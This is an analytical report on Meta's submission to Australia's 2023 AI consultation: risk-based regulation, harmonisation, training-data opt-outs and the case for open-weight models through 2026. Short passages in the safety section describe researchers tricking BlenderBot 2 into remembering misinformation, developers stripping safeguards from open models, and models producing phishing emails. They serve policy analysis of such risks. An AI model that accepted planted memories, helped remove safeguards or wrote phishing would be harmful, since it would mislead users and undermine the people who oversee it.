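# Meta's submission to Australia's 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation

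## The 2023 consultation and Meta's part in it

On 1 June 2023 the Australian Government opened a consultation on how it should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, with 20 questions for the public. It extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August and received 510 submissions. One came from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and is listed as submission 478 on the department's consultation hub.

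Meta had an interest in the outcome as both a user and a developer of AI. It uses AI throughout its own services to rank posts, place advertisements and find content that breaks its rules. It also builds large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and publishes them for others to download. It released one of them, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, while the consultation was open.

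### Why the government asked

Investment in AI was growing, but Australians had little confidence in the technology and had been slow to adopt it. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023) explains that the government expected regulation fit for the new risks to raise confidence and, in turn, adoption. The consultation therefore aimed both to put safeguards in place, especially for high-risk uses and automated decisions, and to give businesses enough certainty to invest (Gizmodo Australia, *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)*, 2023). Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, called this "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with" in *Safe and responsible AI*, the statement that launched the consultation.

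The department's concerns included deepfakes made to influence democratic processes, misinformation, systems that encourage self-harm, and bias on grounds such as race or sex, according to *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sidley. The department also warned that companies owning large, rich data sets could keep competitors out of the market, according to *Mind the Gap*, a note by the law firm Cornwalls. This warning is relevant to Meta because it holds so much user data.

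The Australian Government did not set out to cover the labour market, national security, intellectual property or purely military AI in the consultation. It used "governance" broadly, to include standards, tools and business practices as well as laws.

The department gave considerable weight to other countries' rules. It described Australia as a "relatively small open economy", and Mellis and Thomas report that it thought harmonising with international policy would affect both the domestic technology sector and Australia's access to AI systems built abroad. But there was no single foreign model to follow. Cyber Daily notes that the department contrasted Singapore's open and voluntary approach with that of Canada, which leaned towards regulation.

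### The laws already in place

Australia had no AI-specific statute in 2023. Its 2019 AI Ethics Framework set out eight voluntary principles, and many general laws applied to AI indirectly. The department listed privacy, consumer, competition, copyright, corporations, online safety, discrimination, administrative and criminal law, as well as the common law of tort and contract. Sector-specific rules also applied, including those for therapeutic goods, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services. For example, AI that works as a medical device falls under the Therapeutic Goods Act.

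Some of the laws on the list had already been applied in practice. DLA Piper's *AI in Australia* (2023) gives the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped people's biometric information from the internet. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner found that Clearview had breached the Privacy Act, and ordered it to stop collecting the information and destroy what it held. DLA Piper also notes that consumer law had already proved useful against misleading conduct involving automated decisions.

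One of the main disagreements among respondents was over whether existing laws go far enough. DLA Piper argued that they mostly act after someone has suffered harm, rather than restraining developers beforehand, and that they can be hard to use. For example, a bank might train an algorithm to decide on home loans using data that leads it to treat some applicants unfairly. Discrimination law offers those applicants a remedy, at least where the unfairness relates to a protected attribute. But an applicant with no legal right to learn how the algorithm reached its decision may never discover the unfairness.

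The department asked about exactly this in question 2, which invited respondents to name risks that existing regulation did not cover.

### The draft risk tiers

The department proposed a draft risk-based approach for new measures, with three tiers and duties that increase with the harm an AI system could do. Sidley traces the model to the European Union's AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating at the time.

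| Tier | Impact | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: "limited, reversible or brief" | Spam filters; personalised shopping recommendations | Basic self-assessment, training for users, internal monitoring and records |
| Medium | High: "ongoing and difficult to reverse" | Judging whether a loan applicant is creditworthy; chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Fuller self-assessment, meaningful human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
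| High | Very high: "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" | Surgical robots; self-driving cars | The most onerous duties, including external audits |

The tiers classify uses of AI, so the same technology can fall into more than one. For example, a chatbot that directs shoppers to the right service desk is low risk, while one that directs people to an ambulance is medium risk. Sidley suggests that a chatbot in a medical setting could be high risk if it led to discrimination against vulnerable people.

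This approach works well enough when somebody knows what a system is for, but less well for a general-purpose AI model, which can be put to many uses, including ones its developer did not plan. A large language model may end up in a spam filter or in a hospital, and nobody can know which when it is released. The department asked about this difficulty in question 19, but its draft tiers did not resolve it. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, objected that the draft neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

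DLA Piper favoured leaving AI to the regulators of each sector over passing a single AI law. It thought the sectoral approach had the advantage of letting banking rules differ from retail rules, but somebody would have to harmonise the treatment of general-purpose AI, which is used across sectors. In its view, a single law would avoid that problem but would be somewhat rigid and could conflict with other laws that touch AI.

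### The questions that mattered most

Two of the 20 questions were central. Question 14 asked whether respondents supported a risk-based approach and, if not, whether there was a better one. Question 20 asked whether such an approach should be "a voluntary or self-regulation tool or be mandated through regulation". A respondent could support a risk-based approach and still want no new legal duties, so that support reveals little without the answer to question 20.

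The second part of Question 20 was about who should carry the duties: public or private organisations, and developers or deployers. A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. A bank that writes its own loan software is both. When one company builds a model and another builds a product on it, a rule that places all the duties on the deployer leaves the developer with none.

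Other questions were whether Australia should ban some high-risk uses and which measures from other countries it should adopt. The options ranged from voluntary codes and technical standards to legislation. In the second part of their article, Mellis and Thomas observed that many of the measures could begin as guidance and later become law, and they expected a mixture of these options.

### Who responded

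The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page gives both 448 and 447 as the number of published responses. The other responses were confidential. In *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) sorted 447 responses by type of respondent. They counted 161 individuals (47 of them anonymous), 106 firms, 66 universities, think tanks and research groups, 65 non-profit organisations, 30 business or trade associations, 5 government bodies and 14 others. Individuals made up 36% of the published responses and firms just under 24%.

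The Australian Government's reply to the submissions, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), gives a much lower figure for people writing in a personal capacity, about 20%, but doesn't explain the method. Part of the gap may come from the denominator, since the published count includes only 447 of the 510 submissions received. If the government also left out the anonymous individuals, 114 remain, or 22% of 510, which is close to its figure. This is a guess, and the 36% is safer to use because anyone can check it against the published list.

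The department also held three ministerial roundtables with 64 participants, a virtual town hall with 345, and eight further roundtables with 140 in total. Aaronson and Moreno could not establish who attended, because the department released no names. They suggest that timing may have helped turnout, since the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported during the consultation. Robodebt was a government scheme that had unlawfully used automated methods to claim back welfare payments.

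On question 14, HSF Kramer (2023), a law firm that had made its own submission, read a sample of the published responses and found general support for a risk-based approach, including from Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Researchers raised most of the doubts. The Gradient Institute thought the approach would miss context-specific risks, and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a university research centre, asked who would classify the risks, since some parties have a reason to underestimate their own.

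Opinions on question 20 varied more. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* advised against voluntary models and against co-regulatory ones, in which industry writes a code and the law enforces it. OpenAI encouraged voluntary commitments for now but also recommended registration and licensing for future generations of general-purpose models. One submission named Meta directly. Guiao's *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability*, written for the Australia Institute, a think tank, asked the government to make Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon disclose which data sets they train their AI on and where the data come from.

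Aaronson and Moreno think the consultation changed policy very little. They placed each country on a scale of public participation and concluded that Australia had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public without being "responsive" to it. That seems somewhat harsh given their own evidence. Of the three countries, they credit only Australia with documenting how officials had used the feedback, and they report that the government answered calls for specialised oversight by setting up a temporary expert group to work on guardrails (duties on those who build or use AI, such as testing it or keeping records). They compared how governments reached people and used their comments, but did not set out to measure the influence of one group against another, so their study leaves open whether companies such as Meta got more of what they asked for than citizens did.

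### Submission 478 and the release of Llama 2

The wording of submission 478 and the date Meta lodged it remain unconfirmed. Meta's position therefore has to come from Meta (2024), its March 2024 submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into AI. Meta cites submission 478 there and says it told the Commonwealth that it "stands ready to collaborate with Australian policymakers". It also addresses several of the 2023 questions, including how to define AI and whether to regulate it by risk. The later submission is an imperfect substitute because Meta was addressing a state parliament and writing after the interim response, which it quotes, so at least some of the argument must be new. Views drawn from it are Meta's views as of March 2024.

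The 2024 submission shows how Meta fits the department's categories. Meta is a deployer because it uses AI to moderate content. It reports that it removed 9.6 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2023 and that its AI found 94.8% of them proactively. Meta is also a developer, and it supplies models to organisations it may have no dealings with. A laboratory at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL adapted Llama 2 into Meditron, a model meant to help guide clinical decisions. If a hospital then used Meditron, the hospital would be the deployer, the laboratory would be a developer, and Meta would be a developer one step further back. Under the draft tiers, the hospital's use might well count as medium or high risk. Questions 19 and 20 left open whether Meta should then have any duty.

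Open release makes this arrangement possible. It means publishing a model's weights, the numerical values that are learned in training and determine the model's output. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. A company that keeps its weights private offers the model only through its own service, where it can turn a user away or correct a fault for everyone at once. A company that releases its weights loses most of that control and cannot recall the copies.

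Meta uses the term "open source", which is not quite accurate for Llama 2. The model was free for research and commercial use, but Saran (2023) reported in *Risks of opening up AI* that its licence came with an acceptable use policy. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a British body for open technology, considered that policy significant.

*Meta and Microsoft Introduce Llama 2 AI and It's Open Source* (Hurler, 2023) covered the release of Llama 2 on the day it happened, 18 July. Microsoft was offering the model on its Azure cloud service, and Meta said that it had trained Llama 2 on 40% more data than the first version. Submissions to the consultation were originally due eight days after the release, and the final deadline was 17 days after it. Whichever day Meta lodged its response, it did so at most a few weeks before the release or shortly after it, so any duty on the developers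 of general-purpose models would have applied to a product that Meta was then putting on the market.

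## What Meta asked for: rules based on risk and aligned with other countries

In its March 2024 submission to the New South Wales inquiry, Meta listed principles for AI regulation and said it shared governments' concern for responsible development. It wanted few new duties, which would apply only to risky uses and match the rules of other countries. These principles date from 2024, and submission 478 may have put them differently.

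### Existing law first

Meta began with the laws listed in the department's discussion paper, from privacy and consumer law to tort and contract. It described them as technology neutral, meaning they forbid a result, such as misleading a customer, whatever tool produces it, so they cover a new kind of AI as soon as it appears. Meta considered these laws "effective to mitigate" the potential harms of AI, including generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video.

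Meta pointed to reviews already under way in case these laws fell short. The Commonwealth had agreed to amend the Privacy Act to deal with automated decisions, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, was looking at AI in its draft industry standards. Meta warned against legislating before anyone had established whether there were "net new, clear and actionable harms". This test is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. Meta justified it by the cost of regulating too early, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise global GDP by 7%, or US$7 trillion.

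Others held similar views in 2023. HSF Kramer reports that National Australia Bank supported AI-specific regulation only as far as needed to close gaps in existing law. But many of the submitters HSF Kramer sampled thought there were such gaps.

Meta suggested sorting policy concerns into three groups: the data used to train a model, what users put into it, and what comes out. Each may fall under different laws and levels of government. For example, copying a novel into training data raises a question of copyright, which is federal law, while a false statement about somebody in a model's output raises one of defamation, which is mostly state law. Meta expected this sorting to prevent duplicate rules and show which problems, if any, were new.

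### Which definition of AI

Meta wanted a definition of AI precise enough to give legal certainty but flexible enough to still apply as the technology changes. It recommended one from an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that can influence its environment by making "recommendations, predictions or decisions" for a given set of objectives.

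This wording was already out of date. OECD member countries had approved a revised definition in November 2023, and the OECD published an explanatory memorandum on 5 March 2024 (OECD, 2024), nine days before the New South Wales inquiry received Meta's submission. The revised definition describes a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for objectives that may be "explicit or implicit". It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, which matters for Meta because large language models produce content. The older wording listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it was arguable whether it covered a chatbot writing a poem.

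The older definition also fits poorly with Meta's reasoning. Meta wanted to focus on systems that "learn and adapt over time" because it thought these raise the new governance questions. But the definition it recommended covers models built manually as well as automatically, and doesn't require a system to learn. The revised version mentions adaptiveness, but only as something that varies between systems.

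### How Meta would handle risk

Meta preferred principles to technical requirements. It argued that a law written around one technique may be obsolete within years, while the law's aims, such as preventing harm, change much less. Meta's *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Harnessing data and digital technology inquiry* (2025) gives an example from privacy law. A law could require security that suits the sensitivity of the data and the current state of the technology, rather than mandate a particular encryption standard. Companies would work out how to comply.

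For the same reason, Meta wanted rules to attach to uses of AI and not to the technology itself. In 2024 it proposed to concentrate on the most sensitive applications, such as those whose decisions have legal or "similarly significant" effects on people. The process would work roughly as follows for a bank that builds its own software to decide on home loans:

- The bank, as provider of the system, assesses the risk itself. Somebody else would do so only in "exceptional, high-risk circumstances".
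- It weighs benefits as well as harms, for example faster decisions against the chance of unfair refusals.
- If the use is high risk, the law may require the bank to explain its decisions, undergo audits, disclose information about the system and let applicants appeal or object.
- If the use is not high risk, none of those requirements apply.

Meta's division is cruder than the department's draft, which had three tiers and set some basic duties even for spam filters, but it is not always more lenient. The department put credit checks in its middle tier and reserved external audits for the top one. A loan decision plausibly has a "similarly significant" effect, so Meta's approach could allow for audits where the draft did not require them.

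The strongest argument for this approach is that it keeps the work proportionate to the risk. Most uses of AI are routine, and a company that must document all of them has less time for the few that could seriously harm someone. Having the provider assess the risk is also practical, because the provider usually knows the system best.

Meta's approach has two difficulties. First, the benefits and harms may fall on different people. The bank would be weighing its own gain from cheaper decisions against the harm to the applicants it rejects. Second, a general-purpose model has no single use to assess at release, which is also a problem for the department's tiers. In the Meditron example, Meta's approach would probably make the hospital or the laboratory responsible for the assessment, and Meta might have no obligations. The Gradient Institute's complaint that the department's draft overlooked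 frontier models therefore applies to Meta's version too.

### Which countries to align with

Meta argued that harmonising AI rules across countries would protect people's information wherever it went, make obligations predictable for businesses, and put companies that operate across borders on an equal footing. The argument is especially strong for a small economy, because developers lose little by skipping it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta confirms it scrapes Australian users' posts for AI training without opt-out* (2024), Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not offer a coming multimodal version of Llama to developers in the European Union (EU), and blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. If Meta was willing to withhold a model from a market as large as the EU, it could also withhold one from Australia.

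But a government that favours harmonisation still has to choose which rules to adopt. In 2024 Meta suggested benchmarking against "regional allies such as Japan, the US and Singapore". It didn't list the EU, although it based its own five "pillars" of responsible AI partly on EU principles. Reset Tech Australia also wanted Australia to align with other countries, chiefly the EU and the UK, but reached the opposite conclusion from Meta about voluntary rules. Google's preferences were closer to Meta's. In its own submission to the Productivity Commission, Google praised the "innovation-friendly" policies of Japan and Singapore, according to the Australian news agency AAP.

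So both sides could cite international practice to support what they already wanted. It is more useful to ask whether a given foreign rule works.

### Objections from the same consultation

Respondents to the 2023 consultation raised several objections to this kind of approach. Meta's 2024 submission contains answers to some of them, though it is not a reply.

Reset Tech Australia opposed voluntary and industry-written rules because of their record with online platforms. When industry drafted codes under the Online Safety Act, the eSafety Commissioner initially rejected them as inadequate. By Reset Tech Australia's count, the commissioner accepted six on the second attempt and permanently rejected two. Only eight companies, including Meta, had signed the voluntary code on misinformation. Telegram and BitChute, which Reset Tech Australia considered known sources of misinformation, had not.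 Reset Tech Australia also cited a poll of 1,502 adults in which 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

Meta argued that prescriptive rules can force rigid processes on businesses they don't suit, while a focus on outcomes leaves companies free to develop better methods. It wanted governments to build on existing standards and codes, including self-regulatory ones. Reset Tech Australia disputed that this is easier for business. It argued that small companies rarely have the skills to draft policy, so they rely on the large platforms to write the rules for everyone.

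This evidence is about harmful content, and AI rules might turn out differently. The safety codes also show that a regulator can get a better code if it has the power to refuse a weak one. The misinformation code is stronger evidence against voluntary rules, because however carefully it is drafted, it doesn't bind companies that don't sign it.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Meta wanted evidence of a new harm before the government acted, whereas Reset Tech Australia wanted the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete.

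The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) agreed with Meta that law should generally target activities and outcomes, and gave the risk-based approach "qualified support". But in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) point out that the party best placed to assess a system may have a reason to underestimate its risk, because a low rating means less work for that party.

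Meta's exception for high-risk cases does not solve this problem, because somebody must decide that a case is exceptional before the assessment is taken away from the provider. If the provider decides, the exception depends on the same assessment it is meant to replace. Meta acknowledged that regulators must "carefully calibrate" how they identify risk, but did not say who should decide which cases are exceptional.

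Weatherall and colleagues suggest two remedies. Governments could require companies to publish some of their risk assessments, or could set default risk categories and let a company show that its system is less risky than the default. The second seems compatible with most of what Meta wanted. For example, a law could presume that decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are high risk and let the provider classify everything else. Reset Tech Australia would go further by having regulators or legislators write the criteria and by adding a category of banned uses.

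**Gaps in enforcement.** Weatherall and colleagues also ask what happens to a company that identifies a risk and does nothing about it, which they call the "or what?" question. A duty to assess risk changes behaviour only if there is a law against the eventual harm and a credible threat of enforcement. In their view, Australia was short of both. Some harms from AI had no legal remedy there, unlike in similar countries, and enforcement often depended on overworked regulators and mediation. They wanted unions and advocacy groups to have more ways to bring cases.

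Meta can partly answer this by pointing to the reviews of privacy and online safety law, which might supply missing remedies. It offered much less on enforcement, which is a serious weakness because its argument relies heavily on existing law, and a technology-neutral statute does little for someone who cannot find out what happened to them or afford to sue.

Guiao demanded, on grounds of consent, that Meta and other developers disclose their training data. People who posted online did not know that companies would use their posts to train AI, and authors had not agreed to the use of their books. Without disclosure, neither group can tell whether a developer has used their work. Guiao also wanted developers to compensate copyright holders.

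Meta replied in general terms that there were "unanswered questions" about how to reconcile transparency with privacy, trade secrets and innovation, and warned that hasty requirements on data could create risks for companies and users. It wanted to limit mandatory disclosure to high-risk applications. Meta also counted its release of models as a form of transparency, but a model's weights do not provide a readable list of its training data. Under Reset Tech Australia's proposal, a model trained on data without demonstrable consent could count as high risk by default, which would have made Meta's proposed limit much less useful to the company.

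### OpenAI's different proposal

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested registration and licensing for future general-purpose models. Registration would let the government know that a model exists, and licensing would let it withhold permission, possibly before anyone had chosen a use for the model. Under Meta's approach, the main duties would come later, when somebody puts a system to a risky use.

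This timing suits the two companies' products. A licence is nearly the last chance to intervene when a company publishes its model's weights, as Meta did to widen access and competition. Regulators have more chances to intervene later if the company keeps the weights private. Licensing could also favour large companies that can afford the process, which would conflict with Meta's view that AI should benefit more than "a handful of companies". Still, OpenAI's suggestion shows that a leading developer could accept duties on models themselves, at least future ones.

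### The opt-out that Australians did not get

Meta asked for rules aligned with other countries, but it later treated Australian and EU users differently. On 11 September 2024, Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director, and Simon Milner, its vice president of public policy for the Asia-Pacific, appeared before a Senate committee on AI. Claybaugh confirmed that Meta trained its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of Australian adults. Users in the EU could opt out, but SiliconANGLE reports that Australians could keep a post out of training only by making it private.

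Buckley reports in *Meta execs face call for EU-style AI opt out for Australians* that the committee's chair, Labor senator Tony Sheldon, wanted Australians to have the same choice as Europeans. Claybaugh replied that the European option was a response to a "specific legal framework". Greens senator David Shoebridge then asked whether the difference was that European lawmakers had set higher standards in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and Claybaugh said, "That's correct."

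Lazzaro (2024), in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to*, took this as an admission that Meta would not act without a law. That conclusion goes a little further than Claybaugh's words, but it is hard to avoid. InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they've been stealing Aussie content to 'train AI tools'* (2024) reports that the executives also said Meta would not extend the European option to Australians, and that one said it was "incredibly helpful to have a lot of data from Australians".

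The testimony is consistent with Meta sincerely wanting harmonised rules, since a company can want one rule everywhere and still follow each country's law in the meantime. Meta had argued in March 2024 that a right to object should apply only to high-risk AI, and it presumably did not consider training on public posts high-risk. But Meta had also argued that harmonised rules would protect people's information wherever it went. It had already built an opt-out for Europeans and could have harmonised its own practice by offering Australians the same protection. It chose not to, which supports Reset Tech Australia's view that companies provide costly protections when a law requires them.

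### Privacy law and "international norms" in 2025

In June 2025 Meta returned to the subject in its submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's advisory body on economic policy. Meta praised the existing Privacy Act for its flexible principles, which it considered generally in line with other countries' laws, but complained that recent developments were moving Australia "out of step with international norms" and could discourage investment in AI.

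Meta still supported harmonisation, but now said governments must pursue it "judiciously". It approved of parts of the GDPR, including a right to have personal information erased in some circumstances, but thought other parts needed improvement. In effect, it was asking Australia to align with the GDPR as Meta wanted it amended. It recommended that both the GDPR and the Privacy Act include innovation and economic interests among their objectives, and that Australia's Privacy Commissioner have a duty to consider them.

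Meta supported risk-based AI rules that could work alongside frameworks elsewhere, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and the 2023 White House commitments. These are voluntary pledges by companies, so aligning with them would not by itself have given Australians any legal right to opt out.

Meta also said it wanted people's posts because models need large amounts of real data to avoid bias and handle language accurately, and because texts without personal information, such as legislation, contain little about how Australians discuss culture or current trends. It called synthetic data, which an AI model generates, unworkable because that model must first learn from other data. This is a good reason not to rely on synthetic data alone, but Meta had used some to train Llama 3.1, SiliconANGLE reported. The need for Australian data doesn't rule out an opt-out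 either, since that would remove only the posts of people who object. Meta did not estimate how much worse its models would be without those posts.

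## Meta's case for the open release of models

In March 2024 Meta also asked New South Wales to encourage "open innovation", which mostly meant letting developers publish their models for others to build on. Meta argued that this widens access to AI, increases competition and makes models safer. The same month, it made a longer and more cautious version of this argument to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing a report on open models.

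### Access

Large language models cost so much to train that companies build most of the advanced ones. Meta argued that experts from other fields can examine and improve these models only if the companies share them. This argument assumes that cost keeps others from building such models, and that having a model's weights is better than paying to use the model through its developer's service.

The first assumption is safe. In comments to the NTIA, Meta cited estimates that training the next generation of models would cost more than US$1 billion within a few years. The second holds in at least some cases. A hospital can run the medical model Meditron on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. Elyza, a Japanese start-up, built a Japanese-language model on Llama 2. Researchers at the University of Maryland used OPT, a language model Meta released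 in 2022, in their work on watermarks, hidden signals that identify text as AI-generated.

These examples show that people use the models, but Meta offered few measurements of the benefit. It called Meditron the world's best-performing open medical language model, which compares it with other models but doesn't show whether patients would do better if a hospital used it. More than 800 applicants sought Meta's Llama Impact Grants for socially useful projects, which is a sign of demand but not yet evidence of results.

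Running free weights also requires computers, which can be expensive. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company ran it on two high-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. A small firm without such hardware can rent the model from a hosting company, but it must then send its data off-site. Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, needs only a personal computer with a single consumer graphics processor.

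The cost of training also weakens the argument. Meta told the NTIA that a company might keep a model private because it had spent so much on it. As models become more expensive, outsiders depend more on companies to release them, but the companies have less reason to do so. Governments may have good grounds to welcome open release, but they can't assume that companies will keep releasing their models.

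### Competition

A start-up that can download a capable model doesn't have to raise the money to train one. Meta told New South Wales that this makes markets more contestable, meaning new firms can more easily challenge established ones. It added in its NTIA submission that open models set a "floor" for competition, since companies can't charge much for a capability that is available for free.

This works only if the free models are good enough to compete with the paid ones. By late 2026 they were, at least for many purposes. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, gives results from Meta's own comparison with other open models:

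- On JobBench, a test of AI agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8. Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31.1.
- On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4. Three Chinese models did better, and the best of them, Kimi K3, scored 85.
- On MCP-Atlas, where a model must work out which of 220 software tools a task needs, it scored 89.2 and beat every rival Meta listed.

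Much of the competition among open models comes from China. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. He describes the best American open models as "behind but relevant" for customers who need the highest performance. Australian businesses gain from this competition whichever country the models come from, so the competition argument supports open release in general better than it supports special consideration for Meta.

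Entrants also need terms that let them compete. Riley reports that developers pay no fee to adapt Muse Spark Open or include it in their own software. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. These terms let firms build products on the model, while giving Meta some control over larger firms that sell the model itself. A start-up that trains its own models benefits less, and may find it harder to charge for them when Meta gives similar ones away.

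In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Distillation would lower the cost of entry further. Meta had used it to make Muse Glimmer from its own larger model.

### Safety

Meta argues that open release makes models safer because thousands of outside contributors will find faults sooner than one company's staff. Zuckerberg has made a similar argument about accidental harm and, according to Time, pointed to the security record of open-source software.

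For outside scrutiny to improve an open model, outsiders must look for faults and report them, and the fixes must reach the model's users. Meta had some evidence that outsiders find and report faults. It told the NTIA that it had tracked dozens of bug reports, feature requests and improvements from developers since releasing Llama 2. Researchers had also found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, into remembering misinformation, and Meta then made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to this.

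The BlenderBot case also shows that the argument's comparison with open-source software is weakest at the last step, where finding a fault has to lead to users being protected. The fix went into the next model, so anyone still running BlenderBot 2 had the old fault. The developer of ordinary software can issue a patch, but Meta conceded to the NTIA that the developer of an open model cannot. Since that developer cannot recall old copies, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

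Meta replied that someone with bad intentions who finds a weakness in a private model is unlikely to report it, which leaves the owner to discover it alone. This is true, but such a person has no more reason to report a weakness in Llama. Open weights do, however, let well-meaning researchers study a model more deeply. That advantage has to outweigh the slower spread of fixes, and Meta gave no figures for either.

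Deliberate misuse is a harder problem. Meta acknowledged that a skilled developer with enough resources may remove the safeguards in an open model. Outside scrutiny does little to prevent this, because that developer doesn't see the missing safeguards as a flaw to fix.

### Meta's replies on misuse

Meta relies partly on testing before release. For Llama 2, it worked with outside partners on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised to publish the full evaluation report later. Outsiders therefore couldn't see the complete evidence until after the release, which Meta could not reverse. Meta also didn't say in the announcement whether it had tested versions retrained to remove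 the safeguards, the case that matters most for misuse.

Meta also set terms of use for Llama 2, which banned illegal uses, planning activities that risk death or injury, intentional deception, and discrimination in areas such as credit and housing. Such terms can restrain a bank, which has a reputation and assets to lose, but they are much weaker against an anonymous fraudster. Meta cannot see how people use its models on their own computers, and it asked the public to report violations.

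In December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools and tests for developers. Weatherall and colleagues' question about enforcement applies here too, because a careless developer can leave the tools out without consequence.

Meta's best reply is that regulators should look at marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with older technology or private models. It took the idea from a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford. The principle is sound, since withholding a model achieves little if criminals have an equally good substitute.

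Meta's example, phishing, was less convincing. In phishing, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Meta argued that language models don't necessarily increase the risk, because phishing is old and does harm only when the recipient acts on the email. But Meta also accepted that the models could produce sophisticated phishing emails at scale. If more people receive better emails, more of them will probably be fooled. Meta's point that language models also help to detect phishing was stronger.

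The strength of the marginal-risk reply depends on which other models are available. In October 2026 an attacker who wanted help with coding could already download a stronger Chinese model, so Meta's release probably added little risk there. That reasoning doesn't apply to tool use, where Muse Spark Open led the open models in Meta's comparison. And if every developer justifies its releases by pointing to its rivals' models, the total risk can keep rising even though each release adds little.

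Meta warned the NTIA that private models create an "illusion of security" because insiders or hackers may steal the weights. That risk is a better reason to guard the weights well than to publish them, because publishing them makes the loss of control certain.

According to Time, Zuckerberg answered concerns about deliberate misuse by saying that governments and large companies have more computing power and can use their own AI to police less sophisticated actors. This is plausible for spam and common fraud, where a defender can block most attempts and tolerate the rest. It is much less reassuring for attacks that need to succeed only once.

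Misuse of open models is hard to measure. A company that hosts a model can search its records for abuse, but it has no such records for copies run on private computers. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one.

### How open the models are

Meta told the NTIA that "open source" has no settled meaning in AI. It used "open" for models whose weights the public can obtain for research and commercial use, subject to a licence. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than the usual open-source terms. Riley reports that, besides the limit on hosting, it bans military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Meta released Muse Glimmer, however, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions.

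Meta does not publish its training data sets with the weights, and it opposed any duty to give third parties access to the data, arguing that this would put people's personal information at risk. This is a fair objection to publishing the raw data, but it doesn't explain why Meta couldn't list its sources, which is closer to what Guiao had asked for in 2023. Similarly, users of Muse Glimmer can alter the model but don't get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

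Keeping the training data secret weakens Meta's own arguments for access and safety. Researchers can see that a model is biased, but without the data they will struggle to trace the cause. They also can't easily tell whether a model did well on a test because its training data included the answers.

### What Meta releases now

Meta told the NTIA that it was "not dogmatic" about releasing models and decided case by case. It had restricted who could use Audiobox, an audio generator, because people might use it to impersonate others' voices, and had withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Fortune (2025) reports that Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" in 2024, but said the same year that a significant change in capabilities might make release unsafe.

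Meta's practice has since moved back and forth:

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Released to researchers first |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Public, under Meta's own licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Private |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Apparently private at launch |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Public, under Meta's own licence |
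| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Unconfirmed |

Muse Spark, which Meta presented as a step towards "personal superintelligence", was the clearest break with the Llama approach. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) describes a year in which Meta mixed open and proprietary models before recommitting to openness in August. Meta then promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time. About two months later, it released them in an adapted version called Muse Spark Open.

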